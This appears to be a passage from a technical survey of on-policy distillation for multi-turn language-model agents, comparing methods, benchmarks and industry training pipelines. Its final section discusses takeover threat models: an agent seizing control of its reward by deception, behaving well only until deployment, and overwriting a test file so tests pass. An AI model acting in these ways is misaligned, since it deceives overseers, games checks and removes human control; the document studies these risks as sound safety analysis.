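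The same paper has a better-matched comparison with other methods, in which all the students had first trained on complete demonstrations. On HotpotQA, reinforcement learning needed roughly four to six times the cost to reach the accuracy of a student trained on short continuations. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores, the OPD student performed worse than the short-continuation student throughout a run that used 9.9 hours on an H100 chip, compared with 0.67 hours for the short continuations.

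### How the student leads the teacher astray

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tested how well a teacher handles the student's mistakes by measuring the teacher's *perplexity* on the student's tokens at each turn. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A value of 5 means that the text was about as hard for the teacher to predict as a series of picks from five equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose steadily over the turns of a run, and it fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. The researchers conclude that errors accumulate until the student reaches situations unfamiliar to the teacher.

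The teacher's perplexity can also be high because it is confident in a good action and the student took a bad one. In *ATOD*, Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) separated the two models' behavior more carefully, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld. The gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities was larger in early turns than in later ones. During training, the student grew more confident in the early turns but remained uncertain in the later ones.

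The two findings are compatible. Suppose early in a run the student gives its chosen token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.45. The teacher's perplexity on that token is 2.2, and the log-probability gap is 0.69. Late in the run, the student gives its chosen token 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.20. Perplexity has risen to 5, but the gap has shrunk to 0.22. Both models' predictions are now uncertain, and the teacher's score hardly distinguishes a good action from a bad one.

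Small gaps can also come from repetition. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, treat each model's next-token distribution as a mixture. A share λ of the probability goes to continuations that the context practically forces, such as another round of a loop, and both models agree on these. The rest reflects what each model would really prefer. They prove that

measured KL ≤ (1 − λ) × KL between the real preferences

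If the models' real preferences differ by 2.0 but the context determines 90% of the probability, the trainer measures a divergence of at most 0.2. On ALFWorld, failed runs often had a lower divergence than successful ones, especially in later turns. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to failed agents falling into loops that both models predict easily. In a search task, failed runs had the higher divergence, as expected, but mostly in the first few turns.

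Other evidence suggests that runs go wrong early. Tan and colleagues identified the turn in each run that scored highest on a combination of disagreement and student uncertainty. It fell in the first fifth of the run in 92% of failures and 56% of successes, and on average came 6.7% of the way through failed runs and 21.3% through successful ones. However, failed runs tend to last longer, since an agent that never finishes continues until the turn limit. If failures lasted 50 turns and successes 16, both averages would fall around turn 3 or 4, so the critical turn may come after a similar number of turns in both.

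### Mixing in the teacher's turns

Li, Zheng and colleagues address drift with Guided-OPD, a method in which the teacher takes every turn at the start of training. The teacher's share of turns falls to zero over the first 80% of training, and the student acts alone for the rest. The trainer minimizes reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's.

Li, Zheng and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher for three smaller ones. They tested the smaller models on ALFWorld, WebShop (an online-shopping simulator) and ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science tasks in text. The table shows the average success rate.

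| Student | Untrained | OPD | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| 1.7B | 6.6% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 4B | 17.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |

The teacher averaged 27.7%. Guided-OPD also reduced its perplexity at every turn, particularly late in the run.

Withdrawing the teacher was essential. When it took a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% of turns throughout training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded on 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, no better than with plain OPD, though its partial-credit scores improved. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the student learned to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but had too little practice at recovering without help. Students in the software experiments did well even though the teacher always took at least 60% of the turns. The two studies used different tasks and training signals, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

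Swapping the two divergences, so that the student's turns used forward KL and the teacher's used reverse KL, lowered the same student's average success from 19.9% to 15.5%.

Guided-OPD's advantage may come only partly from keeping the student in situations familiar to the teacher. Its early training consists mostly of demonstrations, and fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs is known to improve later distillation. The paper does not compare Guided-OPD with ordinary SFT followed by plain OPD, which would help separate the two effects.

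### Giving some turns more weight

Another approach still lets the student choose the actions but changes how much each turn counts. In the billing run, the decision to run the tests takes up 30 of the 430 scored tokens, so averaging over tokens gives it 7% of the weight, compared with 42% for the edit on turn 2. The imbalance grows across many runs because only some reach the later turns. In Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the first three turns accounted for nearly half of the loss, while the last third of the turns they could measure reliably accounted for about 4%.

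TurnOPD gradually shifts from weighting each token equally to weighting each turn equally. Halfway through, the test command would count for 13.5% and the edit for 31%. Weighting turns equally from the start would be risky, because the late turns provide few examples and their scores are noisy.

TurnOPD also shortens the runs. The trainer calculates the average depth at which the student and teacher diverge, giving less weight to turns that few runs reach. It cuts off new runs near that depth or the turn by which 80% of successful runs have finished, whichever is later. Occasional full-length runs keep the estimates up to date.

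For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, 100 training steps gave these results:

| Method | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| OPD | 83.0% | 4.42 hours |
| Shorter runs only | 82.8% | 1.96 hours |
| Turn weighting only | 85.1% | 2.59 hours |
| TurnOPD | 86.3% | 1.93 hours |

Cutting the late turns barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that plain OPD had been learning very little from them. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On WebShop, TurnOPD reached 82.8%, compared with 81.7% for OPD. On a search task it scored slightly lower than OPD, 47.2% compared with 47.8%, but took a third less time.

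Tan and colleagues weight each turn by its disagreement d and the student's uncertainty h, both scaled from 0 to 1 within the run:

weight = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

A turn with little disagreement (0.1) but high uncertainty (0.8) gets a weight of 0.82, so a late turn can keep its influence even when the two models appear to agree. Removing these weights lowered average success on ALFWorld and WebShop from 83.9% to 80.7%. But ATOD also adds an outcome reward to the student's update, so that result does not show the effect of distillation alone.

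*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher to identify which turns need correcting. Given the student's action and the environment's response, the teacher labels each turn "skip", "weak" or "strong". These labels give the turn's scores a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, which the trainer multiplies by a measure of the teacher's confidence. A failed tool call automatically counts as "strong". Unlike an ordinary teacher score, the label can take an action's immediate consequence into account, so an error caused by a malformed command, for example, would raise that turn's weight.

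Selecting turns can help, but the advantage depends on which teacher and student are paired. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 61.9% to 70.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the same student reached 73.9%, slightly below the 74.9% it reached under plain OPD.

### Restarting from saved states

In a single run, the trainer sees only one consequence of each decision. Chen and colleagues show it others by restoring the environment to an earlier point, from a saved copy or by replaying the actions, and having the student continue from there again. For the billing agent, the trainer could restore the shop's code as it was before turn 2. The student might this time keep the line it had deleted, and the teacher would then score a run in which the tests pass on turn 3.

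BranchOPD restarts each run from three points, chosen because the student was uncertain there and the teacher disagreed with it. The student continues twice from each point, giving seven trajectories including the original. The teacher scores all the new tokens, and the shared beginning counts only once. Unlike reinforcement learning methods that also sample branching runs, BranchOPD doesn't compare the branches by reward or check which ones succeeded.

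Chen and colleagues found that their agents often began a response with a stray formatting tag. They added a small extra loss to discourage this, which they call protocol-boundary repair, and gave it to the competing methods too. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the ALFWorld teacher was a general 30-billion-parameter one. Averaging familiar and unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks gives the following success rates:

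| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 35.8% |
| OPD | 42.7% |
| OPD with repair | 49.3% |
| OPD with repair, seven separate runs | 48.9% |
| BranchOPD, random restart points | 48.5% |
| BranchOPD | 56.5% |
| Teacher | 51.8% |

Nearly half of the total gain over plain OPD came from fixing the formatting. Neither seven separate runs nor branches from random points did better than a single run, so the gain from branching depended on choosing where to branch. The lead over repaired OPD was 3.1 percentage points on WebShop, or four tasks out of 128, and about half a point on question answering with search.

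On ALFWorld, BranchOPD generated 19% fewer tokens than seven separate runs would have needed, but more than five times as many as plain OPD with one run. These counts exclude the teacher's scoring and restoring the environment. Restoring a text game is easy, but it may be impossible to restore the earlier state after an agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

The student's lead over its teacher is 13 tasks out of 274, so it is suggestive but not firmly established. If the lead is real, it could be because the student practiced at length on ALFWorld and had its formatting errors corrected, while the teacher had never trained there.

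### How much skill comes without an outcome reward?

Several groups have run plain OPD on ALFWorld without using outcome reward in the student's updates. When a study reports results for both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the table shows their average.

| Study | Student | Before | After OPD | Teacher | Was the teacher trained on the task by reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 0.6B | 0.2% | 17.9% | 42.2% | No |
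| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 1.7B | 7.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% | No |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 4B | 28.2% | 31.8% | 42.2% | No |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | 0.6B | 1.1% | 55.9% | 64.3% | No |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | 1.7B | 25.9% | 61.0% | 64.3% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 4B | 35.8% | 42.7% | 51.8% | No |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.6B | 0.8% | 76.6% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | 1.7B | 10.2% | 72.7% | 76.6% | Yes |
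| Tan and colleagues | 4B | 24.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% | Yes |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | 1.7B | 0% | 83.0% | 90.8% | Yes |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | 4B | 8.2% | 91.8% | 90.8% | Yes |

Absolute scores cannot be compared between studies, because the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores anywhere from 8% to 36% depending on the setup. Within each study, though, a student that could complete almost no multi-step tasks learned to complete a large share of them, and its best score was usually close to the teacher's. The highest-scoring students had teachers that had already become good at ALFWorld through reinforcement learning.

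Students learn little from a weak teacher. On ScienceWorld, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter teacher succeeded on only 10.7% of tasks. After OPD, the 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 3.4% to 4.7%, while the 0.6-billion-parameter student fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. On question answering with search, where the same teacher got 35.9% right, the larger student rose from 18.3% to 30.1% and the smaller from 5.7% to 25.5%.

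Some of OPD's reported advantage over copying demonstrations is exaggerated. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the smallest student reached about 4% on ALFWorld with SFT and 56% with OPD. But they trained all methods for one pass at the same low learning rate, and SFT may need more. Chen and colleagues report a smaller and more believable gap. Distillation on fixed data reached 38.3% on ALFWorld, about four points below plain OPD, and was five to seven points behind on the other two benchmarks.

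OPD's advantage over reinforcement learning is greatest for the smallest students. Tan and colleagues report average scores across ALFWorld, WebShop and search of 67.7% for OPD and 33.2% for GRPO at 0.6 billion parameters, and 64.9% and 40.3% at 1.7 billion. At 4 billion the two were about level, at 68.1% and 68.9%. The two smaller students learned from that 4-billion-parameter GRPO model, so the skill they gained through distillation originally came from reinforcement learning. With a general teacher, Chen and colleagues found that plain OPD scored well below GRPO on ALFWorld (42.7% against 51.1%), although BranchOPD scored higher than GRPO.

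The student's training can also use task success outside the loss, for example to choose which runs to keep or how long they should last.

| Method | How task success affects the student's training |
|---|---|
| DAgger-style training on SWE-Gym | It does not, but the trainer discards runs that submit no valid patch |
| Handover to an expert (Lauffer and colleagues) | The trainer keeps only runs that pass the tests |
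| Short teacher continuations | It does not, though another variant continues only failed runs and keeps only successful continuations |
| Guided-OPD | It does not |
| SAGE-OPD | It does not, but failed tool calls give a turn full weight |
| TurnOPD | Successful runs help set the length of later ones |
| ATOD | An outcome reward is part of the update |
| BranchOPD | It does not |

The cleanest evidence comes from Guided-OPD, SAGE-OPD and BranchOPD on ALFWorld, which train the student without using task success or a teacher trained on the benchmark. Their students have at most 4 billion parameters and work in text simulators with short lists of possible actions. For realistic software work, the evidence from training without a success filter comes mainly from Li, Qiang and colleagues, whose best student solved about 30% of the issues.

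## Where does reward enter pipelines that use on-policy distillation?

Researchers who leave outcome reward out of a student's training usually want to measure what distillation achieves without it. Companies that build models for release don't have this reason to exclude it, and most of their published recipes use task success somewhere. They can use it to train the teachers before distillation, include it in a teacher's input or the student's loss, or use it to select which runs to keep. In several of these cases, the student's loss contains no reward.

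### One model from many specialists

A model trained on mathematics, software and conversation together often gets worse at one while improving at another. Several developers avoid this with *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. They train a separate specialist for each subject, mostly by reinforcement learning, and then distill all the specialists into one student.

The electronics company Xiaomi used this method for a model with 309 billion parameters, which it describes in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). After pretraining there were three stages:

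1. Xiaomi fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work. Its own specialized models had written the responses.
2. It trained specialists by reinforcement learning in mathematics, general reasoning, safety, coding, search and tool use. The agent tasks alone numbered about 320,000. On a coding task, the specialist read and edited files, ran commands, and earned a reward that depended on unit tests.
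3. The student attempted tasks from every subject. The trainer sent each attempt to the specialist in that subject and computed a teacher score for every token.

The update in the third stage used

advantage = teacher score + α × outcome advantage

The outcome advantage, weighted by α, comes from a reward for the whole attempt, as in GRPO. Xiaomi gives this sum as its default.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | How the best teacher was trained |
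|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | Reinforcement learning |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | Reinforcement learning |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | Reinforcement learning |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use in conversation) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | Reinforcement learning |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | SFT |
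| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 | The student's own starting checkpoint |

In domains where the best teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, the student scored within a point of that teacher or higher. In web search, the student closed less than a third of its gap to a fine-tuned specialist, and in creative writing it got worse.

How much the outcome term contributed is unclear. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by Xiaomi's own team, reports the same scores for this model but describes a final-stage loss that has no outcome term.

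Ma and colleagues' smaller experiment is easier to interpret. They used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, in mathematics, instruction following and software, from one fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They then distilled the specialists back into that same fine-tuned model. In this stage, the student's updates used only teacher scores, with no test results. Its score on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 35.8% to 50.4%, close to the software specialist's 51.2%.

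Averaged over the three subjects, the student kept 94% of the specialists' gains. Reinforcement learning on all subjects at once achieved 88%, and fine-tuning on the specialists' runs achieved 82%. The student's lead over reinforcement learning is modest. In software, it solved eight more tasks out of 500, with one attempt at each.

Ma and colleagues also report that distillation reached its best software performance after about 30,000 attempts, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more per subject. But the software specialist had already trained on about 150,000 attempts of its own. The pipeline therefore still included graded practice, which took place in another copy of the model that started from the same checkpoint as the student.

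That shared starting point was essential. The math specialist raised the student's score on AIME 2026 from 54.5% to 65.3%, whereas teaching the same student with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model instead lowered it from 54.5% to 51.6%. With a loss computed over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the larger teacher reduced the score to below 1%.

The cycle can also repeat. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train new math and instruction specialists from the distilled student, then distilled again. The student's share of the original specialists' gains rose from 94% to 99%.

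### Reward before, during or after distillation

Other developers use the same ingredients in a different order.

| Model | Teachers | Where the student itself trains on outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists and the student's starting checkpoint | In the distillation loss, by default |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Not in the final stage, where distillation replaced reinforcement learning |
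| GLM-5 | Earlier checkpoints from the same pipeline | In the stages before distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Specialists, and the student itself for subjects without one | In a stage before distillation |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | A teacher model | In a stage after distillation |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest separation between reinforcement learning and distillation. Each specialist went through fine-tuning and then GRPO. Outcome reward came from tests and answer keys or, for tasks that no program can check, from a model that graded the attempts against a written rubric. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous pipeline with distillation, which merged the specialists. The distillation compared full distributions because sampled-token scores had too much variance and often made training unstable. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly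 describes twelve specialists and a distillation stage whose only objective is the divergence from the teacher. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four specialists and forward KL.

*GLM-5* (2026) uses distillation to restore earlier skills that the student loses as it goes through several reinforcement learning stages in sequence. The final checkpoints of those stages serve as the teachers. The trainer needs only one attempt per task, because it no longer compares a group of attempts to compute an advantage.

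In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA distilled twice into a student that had already trained on verifiable rewards. The second round added teachers that started from the first round's student. The software teacher worked for up to 200 turns per task and received a reward of 0 or 1 from hidden tests, while the search teacher learned by fine-tuning alone. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "teacher" in a recipe whether a model learned its skill from reward. In the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA keeps the general arrangement for the larger of the two models and adds teachers for video and visual tools.

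*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reverses the order, with distillation after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences last. A pure distillation stage can thus prepare the student for agentic reinforcement learning by helping it succeed often enough early on for the reward to be informative.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

All these pipelines need a specialist that is better than the student. *On-policy self-distillation* instead uses a copy of the student with privileged information in its prompt. Song and Zheng distinguish three methods by what the trainer adds to the prompt: a solution in OPSD, a demonstration in SDFT, and feedback in SDPO.

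*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues) introduced OPSD for mathematics. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The trainer gives that attempt and a correct solution to a frozen copy of the original model, then compares the copy's next-token probabilities with the student's at every position.

SDFT works the same way with a demonstration of the task. It moves the student toward the probabilities the model assigns to the student's attempt after reading the demonstration.

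OPSD matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy using only the first 1,024 tokens of one attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Within the first 100 steps, more than half of GRPO's batches gave no signal because the attempts all succeeded or all failed. OPSD learns from an attempt whether or not it is correct, and many of its attempts stop before reaching an answer to check. The outcome information it uses is a working solution to the problem, not a score for the attempt.

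Giving the teacher the correct solution may matter less than it seems. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a solution to a different math problem and told it that the problem was different. An 8-billion-parameter student's average score on three math competitions rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 41.4% when it saw the unrelated one. A 4-billion-parameter student's average rose from 18.7% to 23.1% and 26.1%, respectively. Showing the teacher only the correct final answer made the smaller student slightly worse than before training. In these experiments, the student seems to have learned a better way of working from a teacher that was shown a worked example, and the teacher didn't need to know the answer.

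Privileged information can also harm the student. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that reason at length before they answer. Self-distillation with privileged information reduced their accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, and the drop grew with the amount of information withheld from the student. Ordinary distillation from a larger teacher improved the students, but giving that teacher privileged information reversed the gains.

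The likely cause is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt does not need to reconsider. A student that is unsure of a step may write "wait" and check its work. Kaur and colleagues found that the privileged teacher penalized such tokens at points where an ordinary teacher supported them, and that the trained students checked and backtracked less. Zhao and colleagues had found that words such as "wait" and "therefore" produced much larger divergences than the mathematics did, so they capped each vocabulary entry's contribution to keep training stable.

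### A teacher that has read the test results

SDPO brings in information about the attempt itself. Hübotter and colleagues introduced it under the title *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The student finishes an attempt, the environment returns feedback such as an error message, and the trainer puts that feedback into the teacher's prompt before scoring. The score for each token becomes

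log q(token | state, feedback) − log p(token | state)

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such methods use verifier outcomes to change the teacher's distribution, while other methods use them to reshape a fixed teacher's signal.

Suppose the billing agent deletes the line on turn 2, and the student and the unaided teacher each give that deletion a probability of 0.5. The score is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the student learns nothing from the mistake under ordinary distillation. The trainer then adds the undefined-name error from turn 3 to the teacher's prompt and asks for a correct repair. The teacher lowers the probability of deletion to 0.05, and the score becomes log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.30. If the tests had passed, the feedback would have given the teacher no reason to avoid the deletion, and the score would have stayed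 near zero.

So the same action in the same state gets a different score depending on how the tests went. This is what a reward does, even though nobody has defined a number for success. The feedback also assigns credit across time, because a failure on turn 3 changes the score of an action on turn 2. The usual sampled-token method does neither. An error message can also carry more information about the outcome than a reward of 0, since it names the missing variable.

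The link to reward is exact in one idealized case. Suppose the trainer tells the teacher that the run will succeed, the student and unaided teacher are identical, and the model's predictions obey the rules of probability. Bayes' rule then gives

score = log P(success | state, action) − log P(success | state)

The right-hand side compares the predicted chance of success after the action with the chance before it. If the agent succeeds half the time overall, 90% of the time when it keeps the line and 10% when it deletes it, the scores are +0.59 and −1.61. The score is an advantage, except that it uses the logarithms of the two chances. Real models follow Bayes' rule only loosely, and the chance of success here is the model's own estimate, so the teacher can misinterpret the feedback in ways that don't arise when a test result is used directly as the reward.

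A failure message needs more care because a model that only predicts a run known to have failed should assign the deletion a higher probability, not a lower one. The prompt therefore has to include a request for a good solution in light of the failure.

When the environment returns only a pass or a fail, a trainer can still build informative feedback. Zhao and colleagues suggest sampling a group of attempts, checking which are correct, and showing a correct one to the teacher that scores the incorrect ones. The pass-or-fail results would then determine the teacher's prompt, and the student's loss would still look like ordinary distillation.

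### Putting the result next to the teacher score

Xiaomi's sum is the simplest way to use both signals. With α = 0.5, a token with a teacher score of +0.98 in a run with an outcome advantage of −1 gets a combined score of +0.48, so the student still learns the token but less strongly. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 keeps the outcome term so that the student isn't limited to what a single teacher can do.

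A *gate* instead uses the result to decide whether the student should listen to the teacher. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, compute each attempt's outcome advantage A, and the total log-probability of its tokens under the teacher (Lₜ) and the student (Lₛ). The trainer keeps an attempt if

(A > 0 and Lₜ > Lₛ) or (A ≤ 0 and Lₜ < Lₛ)

and drops it otherwise. Kept attempts go through ordinary distillation with reverse KL.

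| | Teacher finds the attempt more likely than the student does | Teacher finds it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt did better than its group's average | Distill | Drop, because the teacher would discourage a success |
| Attempt did not | Drop, because the teacher favors a failure | Distill |

The gate treats successes and failures less evenly than the table suggests. Attempts come from the student, so on average they are more likely under the student than under the teacher (the average gap is the reverse KL). Most successes and most failures therefore fall in the right-hand column, where the gate drops the successes and keeps the failures. This fits Armandpour and colleagues' finding that a teacher's guidance is useful mainly on attempts that end in a wrong answer. The gate also handles all attempts at a problem as failures if every one succeeds, because each then has A = 0.

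With a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher, ordinary distillation raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.6 to 50.9, and the gated version raised it to 53.7. Both made the student worse at following instructions. Its score there fell from 52.2 to 46.1 with ordinary distillation and to 48.7 with the gated version. The gate let through about 90% of tokens early in training and 70% later.

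*DiffGate* (2026) uses the verifier to choose failed attempts for extra guidance from the teacher. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the trainer uses the verifier to check the teacher's own answers to a problem as well as the student's, before deciding whether to rely on the teacher's scores.

For agents, one bad turn can spoil an otherwise good run, so a gate on whole runs is crude. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, test individual turns. They restore the environment to a turn where the student and teacher disagree sharply, then let the student finish the task twice, once after its own action and once after the teacher's. If the student succeeds only after the teacher's action, they give that turn extra weight in the distillation loss. The direction of the update still comes from the teacher's scores on what the student originally wrote.

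Before training, the researchers used repeated trials of this kind to measure how often the teacher's advice helps. Among the turns with the largest disagreements, the teacher's action rescued the student in 8.8% of cases and caused a failure in 10.8%. Another comparison found that at 20.6% of these turns, the teacher could usually finish the task after the teacher's action, but the student rarely could. These measurements show in language models the same problem that the short road between the cliffs illustrated in the discussion of AggreVaTe.

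The table gives average success rates over three training runs for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a general 32-billion-parameter teacher.

| Training | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary distillation | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| Reweighted turns, no outcome check | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Extra weight on large disagreements, no outcome check | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| Full method with outcome check | 16.6% | 45.7% |
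| Teacher | 28.2% | 48.0% |

On WebShop, ordinary distillation barely improved the student, while the full method brought it close to its teacher. Checking outcomes added about 11 points over the nearest version without the check, but less than 2 on ScienceWorld. The trainer gave extra weight to fewer than 1% of all turns, and doing so lengthened each training step by 42% to 48%. A small amount of outcome information can therefore have a large effect, and someone who looked only at the distillation loss would see the weights but not where they came from.

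### Keeping only the runs that pass

The least conspicuous way to use reward is to throw away failures. Suppose the student attempts a bug several times and the trainer fine-tunes it on the attempts that pass. With R = 1 for a pass and R = 0 for a fail, the average update is

average of R × ∇ log p(run)

Training only on the attempts that pass is a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues derive this for STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer. If one attempt in four passes, filtering gives the attempts weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log p averages to zero over the student's own attempts, but it makes the updates less noisy and lets the student learn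 directly from failures.

The equivalence holds only while the runs come from the current student. A trainer who makes many passes over one collection of successes is soon training on runs from an earlier version of the student, and the results can be poor. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, student models gained little or got worse when they trained on their own successes.

Filtering a *teacher's* runs by outcome adds information about which actions succeed, although it is not a policy gradient for the student. Suppose a teacher edits one line half the time and replaces the whole file half the time. The one-line edits pass the tests 90% of the time, and the file replacements pass 30% of the time. Among the passing runs, 75% are one-line edits. A student that copies these runs learns to prefer the one-line edit, even though the teacher chooses both repairs equally often.

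*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers typically remove incorrect demonstrations before fine-tuning, because SFT makes every example more probable regardless of its quality. For one of its specialists, NVIDIA had another model generate math solutions and kept only the roughly 545,000 that a judge model marked correct. For programming, it kept solutions that compiled, which is a much weaker test. NVIDIA also dropped problems that a specialist had already solved in all eight attempts. This last filter carries the least outcome information, since it affects which problems the model practices on but not which actions become more probable.

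### From no outcome information to full outcome reward

The table orders six kinds of training by how much the results of the student's own attempts affect its updates.

| Training | What the result of the student's attempt does |
|---|---|
| Guided-OPD with a general teacher | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-V4's distillation from specialists | Nothing, but the teachers' probabilities reflect rewards for their own attempts |
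| Reward-gated distillation | Decides whether the student learns from the teacher on this attempt |
| SDPO | Changes the teacher's preferences, and so the score of each token |
| Fine-tuning on the student's successful runs | Decides by itself which runs become more probable |
| GRPO | Makes successful runs more probable and failed runs less so |

Even the top row isn't entirely free of reward. Guided-OPD's teacher belongs to the Qwen3 family, whose largest models were trained with reinforcement learning, though not on the household tasks that the student was learning.

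DeepSeek-V4's position in the table depends more on the choice of measure than any other pipeline's does. Its student can complete the distillation stage without having any of its attempts graded. But counting graded practice across the whole pipeline would move DeepSeek-V4 to the other end of the table, because more than ten specialists each used GRPO to learn the skills that the student then copied.

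## Does training without an outcome reward remove the dangers of agentic reinforcement learning?

In DeepSeek-V4's final training stage, nobody has to grade the student's attempts. The case for restricting agentic reinforcement learning rests largely on what reward does to a capable agent, so only part of it applies to a student trained this way. Training on teacher scores alone does little to encourage the student to discover new ways of raising a reward. But the student still copies whatever its teacher has discovered, and experiments on chat models show that bad behavior passes from teacher to student quite easily.

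### The argument against long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, consider an agent that aims to maximize its reward. People control that reward and may withhold it. If the agent plans far ahead and much better than people do, it has a strong incentive to take that control from them, by deception if necessary.

Cohen went through the assumptions behind an earlier version of this argument on a 2024 podcast from the Center for AI Policy:

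- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth the cost.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the delivery of its reward would pay off.
- Experimenting with such interference is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking control.

An agent that meets all five would probably seize control of its reward and set it to the maximum. After that, it could only do better by making an interruption less likely. The probability of an interruption never reaches zero, so the agent could always use more resources to reduce it.

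The argument depends on a long horizon. Cohen has proposed a safer design in which the agent works with a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside can affect the reward the agent is trying to maximize, so it has no reason to influence the outside world.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues apply the argument to *long-term planning agents* in general, not only those trained with reinforcement learning. Their definition covers any algorithm designed to make plans and to favor whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better in the long run. They propose that developers not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Tests on a finished agent can't replace this rule, because an agent that recognizes a test can behave well until it is deployed.

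The proposal would judge which agents are too capable by the resources used to train them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* points out that training compute is the only specific measure the proposal suggests. Distillation makes that measure less reliable, because a student can match its teacher with a small fraction of the compute used for the teacher's reinforcement learning. A threshold applied only to the student's own training run could therefore miss the student.

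Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate humans because, as he and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a model that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Much of the paper answers the objection that a goal-directed part inside the imitator might take control of it. One reply is that such a part would have affected only the computation it belongs to, so nothing would have led it to model its effects on the outside world.

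That reply applies equally to a student that imitates a machine, but the main argument does not, because it depends on the target being human. If the teacher is an agent that learned from reward, a student that seizes control might be imitating it accurately.

### Which assumptions hold for a distilled student?

Some of Cohen's assumptions are about how capable the agent is and what is possible in the world, and the training signal doesn't determine whether those hold. The signal has more effect on whether the agent learns that it benefits from interfering with its reward.

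Suppose the billing agent overwrites the shop's test file so that every test passes. An outcome reward would make the overwrite more probable, even if the developer hadn't foreseen it. In sampled-token distillation with a discount of zero, only the teacher's scores count, so the passing tests make no difference. If the teacher would rarely overwrite a test file, the student learns to avoid doing so.

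Distillation also seems to involve little discovery. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a student before and after training on competition math. With one teacher, its accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when they gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts and checked disputed solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. Reinforcement learning often shows the same pattern on such problems, so this is weak evidence that distillation differs from it.

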